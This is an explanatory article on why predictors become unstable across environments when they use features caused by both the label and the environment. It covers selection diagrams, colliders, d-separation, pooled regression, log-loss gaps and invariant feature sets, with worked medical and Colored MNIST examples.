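# Why predictions become unstable when they use features caused by both the label and the environment

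## Environments, causal graphs and the rules of d-separation

A predictor is a rule that estimates an unknown fact about a case, its label, from measured facts about it, its features. Statisticians and engineers fit such rules to past cases whose labels they know, then apply them to new ones. The new cases often come from a different setting, or environment, such as another hospital, another country, or the same hospital some years later. A rule that predicts well in one environment may predict badly in the next. This can happen when the rule uses a feature that depends on both the label and the environment. With a causal graph, which is a drawing of what affects what, we can find such features and work out which others are safe to use.

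Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe how the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, built by Homer Warner in 1961, failed on data from elsewhere. Models built from electronic health records have the same weakness today. Adding a new hospital's data to the training set can raise performance there to the original level, but performance at a third hospital can still fall to nearly random.

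We can build a simple example from their discussion of heart attacks. Let the label Y be whether a patient is having a heart attack, in which heart muscle suddenly dies. One feature, X₁, is how far plaque has narrowed the patient's arteries, a risk factor that comes before the attack and helps cause it. The other feature, X₂, is the reading from a blood test. An attack raises this reading because dying heart muscle releases enzymes into the bloodstream. The reading also depends on the instruments and reagents in the hospital's laboratory, so the same blood may give different numbers in two hospitals. Let E be the hospital. Then X₁ affects Y, while Y and E both affect X₂. Real records are messier, since clinicians rarely observe the causes and effects of a disease directly and hospitals also differ in whom they test and when, but two features are enough for the basic rules.

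### Kinds of distribution shift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of features and label. Distribution shift means that this joint distribution differs between the environment in which researchers fit a predictor and the one in which somebody uses it. The usual classification starts from two ways of splitting the joint distribution into factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

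A predictor tries to estimate P(Y|X), the distribution of the label given the features. It is a distribution because the same features can occur with different labels. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses this formulation to allow for noisy labels and unrecorded causes, whereas older theory often treated the label as a fixed function of the features.

*Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the standard definitions. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a hospital in a retirement town sees more patients with narrowed arteries, but a given degree of narrowing carries the same risk there as anywhere else. Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes rarer or more common but looks the same in those who have it. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes but P(X) stays the same, as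 when two hospitals treat identical populations but apply different diagnostic criteria. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models in the Presence of Student Concept Drift* (2025) calls concept shift perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, since the quantity that changes is the one the predictor estimates.

These categories overlap, because label shift also alters P(Y|X), by Bayes' rule. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 cases in the test data from Duke were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory. Suppose that at both sites a test comes back positive for 90% of malignant masses and 10% of benign ones. A positive result would then mean an 89% chance of malignancy at Duke and 76% at Emory. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) gives the example of a COVID-19 model trained in the winter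 of 2021, which would overestimate the chance of infection in the winter of 2024. If the new frequency of the disease is known, correcting the predictions is fairly simple, because one can substitute it for the old frequency in Bayes' rule. However, label shift rarely occurs alone. The patients at Emory were also younger than those at Duke, and a higher proportion of them were Black.

The enzyme test fits none of the three definitions. If two hospitals have identical patients but different laboratory equipment, P(Y) is the same in both but P(X₂|Y) differs. P(X₂) therefore differs too, and in general so does P(Y|X₂). Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call the equivalent problem with scanners and imaging protocols "acquisition shift" and distinguish it from a change in the patients' anatomy. The two are easy to confuse if one looks only at images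 and labels. To tell them apart, one has to ask where the change entered the data-generating process.

Any method is also limited without an answer to that question. Cho imagines a new environment in which the rule is exactly reversed, so that whatever made Y = 1 likely now makes it equally unlikely. Every improvement on the training data then makes the predictor worse there. A method therefore has to assume some restriction on how environments may differ, and a causal graph is one way to write that restriction down.

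### Structural causal models

A structural causal model specifies how each variable gets its value. As Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, define it, the model is a collection of assignments, one for each variable. Each assignment is a function of the variable's direct causes and of a noise term, which stands for everything else that influences the variable, and the noise terms are independent of one another. For the heart attack example the assignments are:

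- X₁ := f₁(N₁)
- Y := f_Y(X₁, N_Y)
- X₂ := f₂(Y, E, N₂)

The sign := works in one direction only. In Cho's example, someone pushes a book across a desk. A harder push changes where the book ends up, but moving the book afterwards does not change how hard they pushed. Probabilities alone do not determine this direction, so it has to come from knowledge of the process. Bayes' rule turns the probability of the position given the force into the probability of the force given the position, and either version describes the same data.

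To get the graph, draw a node for every variable and an arrow from each variable on the right of an assignment to the one on the left, leaving out the noise terms. The result here is:

X₁ → Y → X₂ ← E

This is a directed acyclic graph, which means that its edges have a direction and that following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. The parents of a variable are its direct causes, the nodes with arrows into it. Its children are its direct effects, and its descendants are all the nodes reachable from it by following arrows. Here, X₁ is the parent of Y, and X₂ is a child of both Y and E. If the record contained a note that a doctor wrote after seeing the enzyme result, the note would be a child of X₂ and a descendant of Y and E.

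Most of the assumptions in such a graph come from the arrows it lacks. The functions f₁, f_Y and f₂ can take any form and may remain unknown, but leaving E out of the assignment for Y assumes that, with the arteries and the noise term held fixed, the patient's hospital has no effect on the attack. Treating the noise terms as independent also rules out a hidden common cause, which is an unrecorded variable that affects two recorded ones. A suspected common cause needs its own node or, in the usual shorthand, a dashed two-headed arc.

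Each assignment represents a separate mechanism, and it should be possible to change one without changing the others. An intervention replaces the assignment for one variable and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For example, installing a new analyser in the laboratory changes f₂ but not how narrowed arteries lead to heart attacks. Pfister and colleagues describe environments in the same way, saying that moving from one to another changes some of the assignments but leaves the others and the graph fixed.

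### The environment as a node

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, introduced the selection diagram to represent those differences. The modeller starts with the causal graph that two populations share. For each variable whose mechanism might differ between them, the modeller adds a separate "selection variable" with an arrow into that variable. The mechanism may differ in its function or in the distribution of its noise. A single environment node E with arrows into all of these variables works equally well for deciding whether the environment and the label are independent.

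An arrow from E to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between environments, by any amount or not at all. Leaving the arrow out is a much stronger claim, because it assumes that the mechanism is identical everywhere. In the example, the arrow E → X₂ allows laboratory equipment to differ between hospitals. The absence of E → X₁ means that artery disease is equally common among the patients of every hospital, which is doubtful, so a cautious modeller would add that arrow. The absence of E → Y means that a given degree of narrowing is equally dangerous everywhere. Drawing an arrow from E to every variable is always the safest choice, but it makes the graph useless, because no mechanism can then be assumed to be shared and nothing carries over from one population to another.

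Unlike the other nodes, E need not be a random variable, so we don't have to assume that hospitals are drawn at random. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) describes selection nodes as indicators of which parts of the process might differ, rather than as standard random variables. Y is independent of E given X if, among patients with the same X, the label has the same distribution in every hospital. This is essentially what it means for a set of features to be invariant.

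Data on the recorded variables may not be enough to determine where the arrows from the environment go, as an example from Pearl and Bareinboim shows. Researchers have tested a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York. They have recorded people's language proficiency but not their age, and proficiency differs between the two cities. One possibility is that the age distributions are the same but New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier. The arrow then goes into proficiency, which doesn't influence the treatment or the outcome, so the Los Angeles result also holds in New York. Another possibility is that proficiency depends on age in the same way in both cities but the age distributions differ. The arrow then goes into age, and because age affects how people respond to treatment, the result may need reweighting. The recorded data can look the same in both cases. Pearl and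 Bareinboim concede that the knowledge needed to place these arrows is more demanding than what an ordinary causal graph requires.

In some applications, people know which mechanisms are likely to vary between environments. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), who applied selection diagrams to prediction in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, give the example of a tool for diagnosing lung cancer. Someone who knows how hospitals work can expect the policy for prescribing aspirin to vary between them and the effect of aspirin on chest pain to stay the same, without seeing data from the hospitals where the tool will be used.

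Cho instead makes the environment an effect of the image and the label, reasoning that a picture containing a low branch and a bird was probably taken in a forest. Pearl and Bareinboim draw arrows out of E and none into it, which is the natural choice when a hospital's equipment alters a test result.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Whether information about E also gives information about Y depends on the paths between them in the graph. A path is any sequence of edges that connects two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. Every intermediate node on a path belongs to one of three patterns, which Castro and colleagues illustrate with sunlight and skin.

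In a chain, A → B → C, A causes B and B causes C. For example, sunlight damages skin cells and the damage leads to cancer, so exposure to sunlight predicts cancer. Among people with the same amount of cell damage, however, exposure doesn't help predict cancer, because in this graph its whole effect runs through the damage. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases with the same value of that variable. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain blocks the path.

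A fork, B ← A → D, behaves the same way, but the association comes from a common cause. Sunlight damages skin cells and also raises vitamin D levels, so people with high vitamin D tend to have more skin damage, though neither causes the other. Comparing people with equal sun exposure removes the association.

In the third pattern, the collider, conditioning on the middle variable opens the path instead of blocking it. Sunlight (A) and genetic predisposition (G) both contribute to skin damage (B), which gives the graph A → B ← G. Sunlight and genetic predisposition are independent, and the path between them stays blocked until we condition on skin damage. If a patient has severe skin damage but has spent little time in the sun, a genetic predisposition becomes more likely. Heavy exposure would have explained the damage by itself, which is why this effect is also called "explaining away".

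The older name for this effect is Berkson's paradox. It strikes many people as wrong at first, so here is an example with counts. Pearl and Bareinboim mention two independent coins and a report that at least one of them landed tails. Suppose the pair is tossed 400 times and each combination comes up exactly as often as expected. The collider is whether there is at least one tail. The last column of the table adds an imperfect witness, who reports a tail in 90% of the tosses that have one and in 10% of those that have none.

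| First coin | Second coin | All tosses | At least one tail | Witness reports a tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Heads | Tails | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Tails | Heads | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Tails | Tails | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| *Share of second coins showing tails when the first shows heads* | | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| *Share of second coins showing tails when the first shows tails* | | 50% | 50% | 50% |

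Over all 400 tosses, knowing how the first coin landed doesn't help predict the second. Among the 300 tosses with at least one tail, if the first coin is heads, the second must be tails. Neither coin influences the other, and the dependence comes entirely from leaving out the 100 tosses in which both were heads.

Conditioning on the witness's report, which is a descendant of the collider, has a similar but weaker effect. Most of the double heads drop out but a few stay in by mistake, so the share of tails after a first head is 90% instead of 100%. The last column gets closer to the one before it as the witness becomes more reliable, and if the witness spoke at random, the coins would remain independent.

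People can condition on a collider without intending to. Castro and colleagues discuss data sets whose curators chose cases based on both the image and the diagnosis, which creates an association between the two that the wider population lacks. A predictor that uses X₂ conditions on it explicitly, because it estimates how Y is distributed among cases with a given value of X₂.

The three patterns combine into a single rule, d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). Following Pearl and Bareinboim's definition, a set S of variables blocks a path if at least one of these holds:

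- the path contains a node in S that sends out an arrow along the path, as the middle of a chain or a fork does;
- the path contains a collider that is outside S and has no descendant in S.

S d-separates two variables exactly when it blocks every path between them. A path is blocked if at least one node on it is blocked.

In the heart attack graph, the only path between the hospital and the label is E → X₂ ← Y, where X₂ is a collider. The empty set d-separates E from Y, and so does X₁ alone. Any set that includes the enzyme reading X₂ does not, because conditioning on a collider opens the path. For example, a high reading is weaker evidence of a heart attack if the laboratory's equipment is known to read high. Conditioning on the doctor's note about the result would also open the path, because the note is a descendant of X₂. If the hospitals' patients also differ in artery disease, the graph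 gains an arrow E → X₁. This creates a second path, the chain E → X₁ → Y, which is open unless X₁ is conditioned on. The empty set then no longer d-separates E from Y, but X₁ alone still does. Dropping features is therefore not a general remedy, because dropping the wrong one can leave a path open.

### From the graph to the data

D-separation is a property of a graph, independence is a property of a probability distribution, and two principles connect them. One is the Markov property: if S d-separates two variables in the graph, they are independent given S in the distribution. This holds for every distribution that a structural causal model with that graph can produce, whatever its functions and noise distributions. It requires no assumption beyond the model itself, but the model may be wrong, and the conclusion no longer follows if the graph omits an arrow that should be there.

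Two variables can be independent even when they are not d-separated. When S leaves a path between them open, Pearl and Bareinboim say only that independence "may or may not hold". Cho gives an example in which it holds by accident. A variable U affects V along two open paths, one through A, which is −U plus noise, and one through B, which is +U plus noise. V is the sum of A, B and further noise, so the two contributions of U cancel exactly, and U and V are independent.

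Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data corresponds to a d-separation in the graph. It fails when effects along different paths cancel exactly. The usual defence is that exact cancellation requires a coincidence in the parameters that a slight change in any of them would destroy. This defence is weaker with little data or few environments, because approximate cancellation may be indistinguishable from exact cancellation. For example, one of two hospitals might have patients with worse arteries but better preventive care. If these differences offset each other, the heart attack rate is the same at both hospitals, even though the hospital (E) affects heart attacks (Y) by two routes. A third hospital whose patients had equally bad arteries but ordinary care would reveal the dependence.

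If a predictor's features block every path between E and Y, the Markov property is enough to conclude that the predictor will be stable. Pfister and colleagues prove a result of this form for the average value of the label without assuming faithfulness. Concluding that an open path makes a predictor unstable does require faithfulness, or at least the absence of an exact cancellation on that path. Researchers need the same assumption when they find that a relationship is the same in all their environments and infer that no open path connects the environment to the label. For that inference, Pfister and colleagues also require the observed environments to differ enough that any dependence on the environment appears as a change in the average label given the features.

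## How a feature caused by both label and environment makes a prediction unstable

In the heart attack example, the hospital has no effect on whether a patient with a given degree of artery disease is having an attack. A rule that uses the enzyme reading still has to change from one hospital to the next. The argument starts from two facts about the test and then applies d-separation:

1. The environment affects the feature (E → X₂).
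2. The label affects the feature (Y → X₂).
3. X₂ is therefore a collider on the path E → X₂ ← Y.
4. A predictor that uses X₂ conditions on it, and this opens the path.
5. Unless the effects happen to cancel, Y and E are then dependent among patients with the same reading. In other words, P(Y|X₂) differs between hospitals.

None of these steps requires an arrow from E to Y. Suppose that 20% of the patients tested at each of two hospitals are having an attack. At the first hospital, readings follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in both groups, averaging 0 in patients without an attack and 2 in patients with one. The second hospital's analyser adds 1 to every reading. By Bayes' rule, a reading of 2 means a 65% chance of an attack at the first hospital. At the second, the same reading is halfway between the two groups' averages, so the chance stays at 20%. A doctor who used the first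 hospital's rule at the second would overestimate every patient's risk.

A feature caused by both the label and the environment is a colliding feature. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) lists an open path through such a child of the environment node among the sources of unstable predictions. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), a feature is colliding if some environment changes a mechanism anywhere on a directed path from the label to the feature, even if the environment doesn't act on the feature itself, as with the doctor's note about the enzyme result. A hidden common cause of the label and a feature can also create a collider, as in a graph that Subbaswamy and colleagues discuss.

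The "unless" in step 5 matters. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

odds of an attack given reading x = (odds before the test) × P(x | attack, hospital) / P(x | no attack, hospital)

If the odds before the test are the same everywhere, the prediction changes only when the likelihood ratio differs between hospitals. Suppose two hospitals use identical analysers, but one loses 2% of its blood samples and the other loses 10%, and "lost" counts as a possible value of X₂. If patients with and without an attack are equally likely to have their samples lost, the loss rate cancels from the ratio. P(Y|X₂) is then the same in both hospitals, even though the label and the environment both have arrows into X₂. The graph shows that a prediction could change between environments, but the size of the change depends on what the environment affects.

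A feature caused by the label can also make a prediction unstable when no collider is involved. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that contains the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, in which Y matches X₁ with probability 0.9 and X₂ matches Y with probability 0.9. X₁ equals 1 half the time in one environment and 60% of the time in another. The probability that Y = 1 given X₂ = 1 is 0.9 in the first environment and about 0.926 in the second. The environment changes how common the label is, through the open chain E → X₁ → Y, but does not directly affect X₂. Adding X₁ to the features blocks that chain. If the analyser reads high, however, adding X₁ leaves the path E → X₂ ← Y open.

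### A linear example

Pfister and colleagues use a linear model that is simple enough to solve by hand. Let the label now be a number, such as the amount of heart muscle that has died, and let c be the amount that a hospital's analyser adds to every reading:

- X₁ := N₁
- Y := X₁ + N_Y
- X₂ := Y + c + N₂

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The shift c is constant within a hospital and differs between hospitals.

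In a hospital with a known c, there are two estimates of Y. One is x₁, which misses Y by N_Y. The other is x₂ − c, which misses it by N₂. The two errors are independent and have the same variance, so the best estimate is the plain average:

mean of Y given x₁ and x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ − c) / 2

Its mean squared error is 1/2. The weights on the two features are the same in every hospital, but the intercept, −c/2, is not.

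Suppose that researchers fit the predictor in a hospital where c = 0. They get (x₁ + x₂)/2. In a hospital with a different c, this prediction is too high by c/2 on average, so the mean squared error there is

1/2 + c²/4

A predictor that uses only X₁ predicts x₁ and has an error of 1 in every hospital. Adding the enzyme reading halves the error in the original hospital, but makes the prediction worse in a new hospital once c² exceeds 2 (|c| above about 1.41). A shift of 1.41 is moderate, since the readings within a single hospital have a standard deviation of 1.73.

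Hospitals may also differ in how noisy the test is. If c = 0 but N₂ has variance s instead of 1, the same predictor has an error of (1 + s)/4, which is above 1 when s is greater than 3 and below 1/2 when s is less than 1. An unstable predictor can therefore do better in a new hospital than in the one where researchers fitted it. It would still be the wrong rule there, because a less noisy test should be given more weight.

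### Pooling several environments

Researchers often have data from several hospitals and fit a pooled predictor, which is one model for all the training environments together, without the environment as an input. Let v be the variance of c across the training hospitals, and measure c from its average there. In the pooled data, x₂ misses Y by c + N₂, which has variance 1 + v, while x₁ still misses it by N_Y, with variance 1. Least squares weights the two estimates in inverse proportion to these variances, which gives the coefficients that Pfister and colleagues report:

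prediction = [(1 + v) x₁ + x₂] / (2 + v)

In a new hospital with shift c, the mean squared error of this prediction is

[(1 + v)² + 1 + c²] / (2 + v)²

This error is larger than the error of X₁ alone when c² exceeds 2(1 + v). The table shows what happens as the training hospitals become more varied.

| Variance of c in training (v) | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Average error in training hospitals | Error at c = 3 | Error at c = 6 | X₁ alone is better when \|c\| exceeds |
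|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 9.50 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 4.56 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.72 | 3.16 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 4.47 |

The weight on X₂ shrinks only when v grows, that is, when the training data include hospitals whose analysers differ more widely. More patients from the same hospitals do not help, because these formulas do not contain the number of patients. A million records from hospitals with v = 1 estimate the weight very precisely, but it is still 1/3. More hospitals don't help either if their analysers differ no more than those already in the data. Pfister and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models with two training environments. As the variance of the shifts grows without limit, the pooled weight on features such as X₂ goes to zero. They assume that each source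 of variation acts on only one variable and that its effects along different paths do not cancel.

The table also shows why ordinary testing misses the problem. In the training hospitals, the average error of the pooled predictor is (1 + v)/(2 + v), which is below 1 for every v. If researchers test the model on held-out patients from those hospitals, they will find that the enzyme reading helps. That conclusion is correct for those hospitals, and on average for new hospitals whose shifts have the same mean and variance. The reason to avoid X₂ is therefore that the shift in a new hospital's analyser may be well outside the range of the old ones.

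A flexible model may be unstable even when the training data is varied enough to protect linear regression. Suppose there are two training hospitals, with c = 10 and c = −10. The difference X₂ − X₁ equals c + N_Y + N₂, so it is close to 10 for nearly every patient in one hospital and close to −10 in the other. A flexible model, such as a neural network, can use this difference to infer a patient's hospital and subtract the right shift. Its training error is then about 1/2, compared with 0.99 for the linear model. In a new hospital with c = 4, it would subtract 10 for almost all patients, and its error would be about 9.6. The linear model, which puts a weight of less than 0.01 on X₂, would have an error of 0.98.

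### The cost in log loss

Squared error suits a numerical label. For a predictor that outputs probabilities, the usual measure is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, log loss is measured in bits, so a predictor that gives each of two labels a probability of 50% always has a loss of 1 bit.

Log loss gives a simple measure of how much the environment matters once the features are known. Compare the best possible predictor that has only the features X with the best possible one that also has the environment E as an input. The first outputs P(Y|X), which averages the rules of the individual environments according to how likely each environment is given the features:

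P(y|x) = Σₑ P(e|x) P(y|x,e)

The second outputs P(Y|X,E). Their average losses are the conditional entropies H(Y|X) and H(Y|X,E), and the difference is

H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,E) = average of log₂ [P(Y|X,E) / P(Y|X)] = I(Y;E|X)

The last expression is the conditional mutual information between label and environment given the features, I(Y;E|X). For fixed values of X and E, averaging the logarithm over Y gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P(Y|X,E) from P(Y|X), which measures how far the first distribution is from the second. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. I(Y;E|X) is therefore zero exactly when P(Y|X) is the same in every environment that can produce those features.

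Chang and colleagues use this gap during training. They fit one predictor with the environment as an input and one without it, and penalise a choice of features if the first has a lower loss. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) extends the identity to imperfect predictors. The expected excess loss of any predictor based on X alone is I(Y;E|X) plus the divergence of its output from P(Y|X), and better training can remove only the divergence.

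In the linear example, if c is normally distributed with variance 1 across hospitals, I(Y;E|X₁,X₂) is about 0.21 bits. Dropping X₂ reduces it to zero. Dropping X₁ instead raises it to about 0.29 bits, because the prediction then relies on the enzyme reading alone. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) gives the same ordering for a graph with two features and concludes that discarding information without considering the graph can make a shift worse.

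Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), is a well-known test case for features caused by both the label and the environment. It uses images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The label is whether the digit is 5 or higher, but the researchers flip it at random in a quarter of cases, so the digit's shape predicts the label with at most 75% accuracy. They then colour each image red or green, depending on both the label and the environment. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the two training environments, but the relationship between colour and label reverses in the test environment. A neural network trained on pooled data from both training environments relied mainly on colour and did worse than chance in the test environment.

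*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. The colour bit is enough to show why a prediction becomes unstable. Let the label Y be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the colour bit X be a copy of Y that each environment flips with its own fixed probability. That probability is 0.1 in one training environment and 0.3 in the other, and each environment supplies half of the data. On the pooled data, the best prediction from X is that Y equals X with probability 0.8, the average of 0.9 and 0.7.

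The cost of not having the environment as an input is easy to compute. With h(p) for the entropy of an event of probability p,

I(Y;E|X) = h(0.2) − [h(0.1) + h(0.3)]/2 = 0.722 − 0.675 ≈ 0.047 bits

This is small, and the pooled rule is right 80% of the time in training. If the test environment flips the label with probability 0.9, however, the rule is right only 10% of the time. Its average log loss rises to 2.12 bits, more than twice the loss from giving each label a probability of 0.5. The best rule for the test environment would have a loss of 0.47 bits, so the pooled rule's excess loss is 1.65 bits, about 35 times its excess in training.

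I(Y;E|X) is an average over a particular collection of environments and puts no bound on the loss in others. It can also be close to zero when the features identify the environment, as with the two hospitals at c = 10 and c = −10. A flexible model could then infer E from the features and do almost as well in training without being given it. A small value may therefore mean that the label hardly depends on the environment, or that the environments compared have too few similar cases.

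To cover the test environment as well, Federici and colleagues introduce a variable T that marks whether a case belongs to the training or the test data. They prove that for any predictor based on X, the excess log loss in training plus the excess at test is at least

I(Y;T|X) / (1 − α)

where α is the smaller of the two groups' shares of the data. If training and test cases are equally common in the flip example, the bound is 0.79 bits. Ignoring X and always predicting 50% gives a total of 0.81 bits, so it is almost the best compromise between these two kinds of environment.

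They also split the total shift between training and test into I(X;T), which measures the change in the features, and I(Y;T|X), which measures the change in the label given the features. In the flip example, I(X;T) is zero because X equals 1 in half of the cases whatever the flip probability. People who monitored only the features would not notice the accuracy falling from 80% to 10%.

### Using the environment as an input

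One response is to give the model the environment as an input. A model that receives the hospital's name can learn a separate intercept for each hospital. In the linear example, it learns (x₁ + x₂ − c)/2 and has an error of 1/2 in every training hospital, whatever its analyser adds. If the predictor will be used only in those hospitals, this is better than dropping X₂.

The model has no intercept for a hospital that was not in the training data. The natural default is the average intercept, which again gives an error of 1/2 + c²/4. Averaged over new hospitals that resemble the training ones, this is 1/2 + v/4. The pooled predictor's average error is (1 + v)/(2 + v), which is smaller whenever the hospitals differ. With v = 4, the average error is 1.5 for the model with separate intercepts, 0.83 for the pooled predictor, and 1 for X₁ alone. The model with separate intercepts does worse than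 the pooled predictor because its weight of 1/2 on X₂ is right within a hospital but doesn't account for differences between hospitals.

Slavutsky and Blei propose treating each environment's intercept as a random draw from a common distribution and averaging over that distribution when the environment is new. They designed this for problems in which the environment affects the label directly. Their model assumes that the features are independent of the intercept, but the colliding feature X₂ violates this assumption because it contains c. With many patients per hospital, the model again puts equal weights on the two features in the linear example. The correct average would weight each possible c by how likely it is given x₁ and x₂, which gives the pooled predictor again. This average is still limited to the environments it includes because, as Slavutsky and Blei point out, combining the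 rules of the training environments can at best recover P(Y|X) for those environments, not for a wider population of environments.

Data from the new hospital may solve the problem. In the linear example, the average of X₂ − X₁ within a hospital is c, so the hospital can estimate its own shift from unlabeled patients. With 200 patients the standard error is about 0.1, small enough to make the correction nearly perfect. However, this works only if the hospitals differ only by a constant shift in the readings. If muscle damage at a given degree of artery disease also differed, the average of X₂ − X₁ would mix the two changes. In the flip example, unlabeled data don't help because X has the same distribution in every environment. The hospital would need labeled cases to discover that the relationship had reversed.

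Sometimes using a predictor creates the new environment. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies people who change their features in response to a published prediction rule. In its example, an insurer estimates the probability of a claim from a car's safety features and its colour. Installing more safety features changes the risk, but choosing another colour changes only the premium. The paper represents these reactions as a choice of environment, with arrows from E into the features that people can change. The insurer cannot collect data from that environment in advance, because customers have nothing to react to until the rule is in use.

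### Colliders that determine which cases enter the sample

So far the collider has been one of the predictor's inputs. A collider can also determine which cases enter the data, and the two situations are easy to confuse because both involve conditioning on a common effect. Cho's graph is an example of the second situation, with the environment as an effect of the image and the label. Under this graph, researchers who take all their photographs in a forest have conditioned on a collider, which can add an association between branches and birds that a broader collection of photographs would not show. Cho admits that the idea takes some "mental contortion", since people normally think of the place as affecting the picture.

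In the heart attack example, patients enter the data regardless of their enzyme reading, so the path E → X₂ ← Y opens only when a predictor uses X₂. Researchers can close it by leaving X₂ out. With a selected sample, the conditioning happens during data collection, so leaving out a feature later does not generally undo it.

Federici and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts cholesterol from blood pressure, fitted to people who came in with chest pain. It overestimates cholesterol at every level of blood pressure, probably because, among people with equal blood pressure, those with higher cholesterol are more likely to have chest pain and therefore to be in the data. Chest pain isn't an input to the model, so it can't be removed as a feature. Without blood pressure, the model would predict the average cholesterol in the sample, which would also be too high.

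The two mechanisms can leave the same pattern in the recorded data. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a version of Colored MNIST in which each digit is first given a random colour, unrelated to its label. In the first training environment, the researchers then keep each digit with probability 0.9 if its colour and label match and 0.1 if they do not. Of 1,000 digits, about 500 match, so about 450 matching digits and 50 others remain. Colour now agrees with the label in about 90% of the data, although neither affects the other. The two agree in 80% of the second training environment and 10% of the test environment. In another version in the paper, the label affects the colour directly, but colour and label agree at the same three rates, so nobody could distinguish the two versions using only the colours and labels.

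They nevertheless call for different remedies. If selection created the association, researchers can remove it by collecting cases without selecting them. Cho recommends this where possible but considers it often unrealistic. If the label affects the colour, an unselected sample from the same environment still shows the association, because the association comes from how the images are produced. For example, including all of a hospital's patients instead of a selected few does not change how its analyser works.

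Dropping the colour happens to work in both versions. It works in the selected version because the researchers keep images with each label at the same rate, whereas people with high and low cholesterol are not equally likely to end up in a chest pain clinic. The selected version is also special because the digit completely determines the label. P(Y|X) for the whole image is therefore the same in all three environments. A model that had learned to recognise the digits would be right in each of them, and only predictions that rely on the colour are unstable.

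*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives a more general reason to establish which mechanism links an attribute to the label. An attribute such as colour, whose relationship with the label changes between environments, can be linked to the label by causation, a common cause or selection. The features that cause the label satisfy different independence conditions in each case, so a training method that imposes one fixed condition on its predictor cannot work for all three, even when the data contain only one such attribute.

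## What it means for a conditional distribution to be invariant

Researchers use the word "invariant" for several conditions, and a feature can meet one of them and fail another. For prediction, the useful condition concerns the label. A set S of features is an invariant set if, among cases with the same values of those features, the label has the same distribution in every environment:

P(Y | X_S = x, E = e) = P(Y | X_S = x, E = e′)

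Here X_S stands for the features in S, and the equation must hold for all environments e and e′ and for every value x that occurs in both. In other words, Y is independent of E given X_S. S is invariant if it d-separates the label from the environment in the causal graph. In the heart attack example, the degree of artery narrowing (X₁) alone is an invariant set, but adding the enzyme reading (X₂) makes the set no longer invariant.

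Whether a set of features is invariant depends on which environments we consider. A set that is invariant across three hospitals may not be once we include a fourth. Invariant features may also predict poorly. For example, if the label is equally common at every hospital, the empty set is invariant, but a predictor that uses no features gives every patient the same probability.

A problem may have more than one invariant set. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) gives a graph of skin cancer with two. One contains two causes of the disease, and the other adds a symptom whose mechanism is the same in both environments. The larger set carries more information, but using it safely requires knowing that the symptom's mechanism doesn't change.

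The definition also covers functions of the features. A neural network that reads X-rays computes a summary φ(X) of the whole image, called a representation, rather than selecting individual pixels. The representation is invariant if Y is independent of E given φ(X). *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) defines a spurious correlation, a term that others often use loosely, as a failure of this condition.

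An invariant set differs from an invariant mechanism. Many methods assume that the process generating the label stays the same while the processes generating the features change. Jalaldoust (2026) points out in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* that concluding that some representation gives stable predictions requires further assumptions, such as the absence of hidden common causes.

### Features with the same distribution everywhere

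Domain-invariant representation learning aims for a different condition, marginal invariance, which means that φ(X) itself has the same distribution in every environment (φ(X) is independent of E). Researchers train a network to summarise each case so that the summary doesn't reveal which environment the case came from.

The idea is appealing when the differences between environments look like a nuisance. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) discusses a network that screened photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance varied considerably between clinics, and possible reasons included the lighting, the age of the cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops to dilate the pupil. It seems sensible to remove from the summary anything that would identify the clinic.

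Marginal invariance doesn't involve the label. The binary flip feature has the same marginal distribution in every environment but is still unstable. Artery narrowing is an invariant set, but its marginal distribution differs between hospitals if one has older patients.

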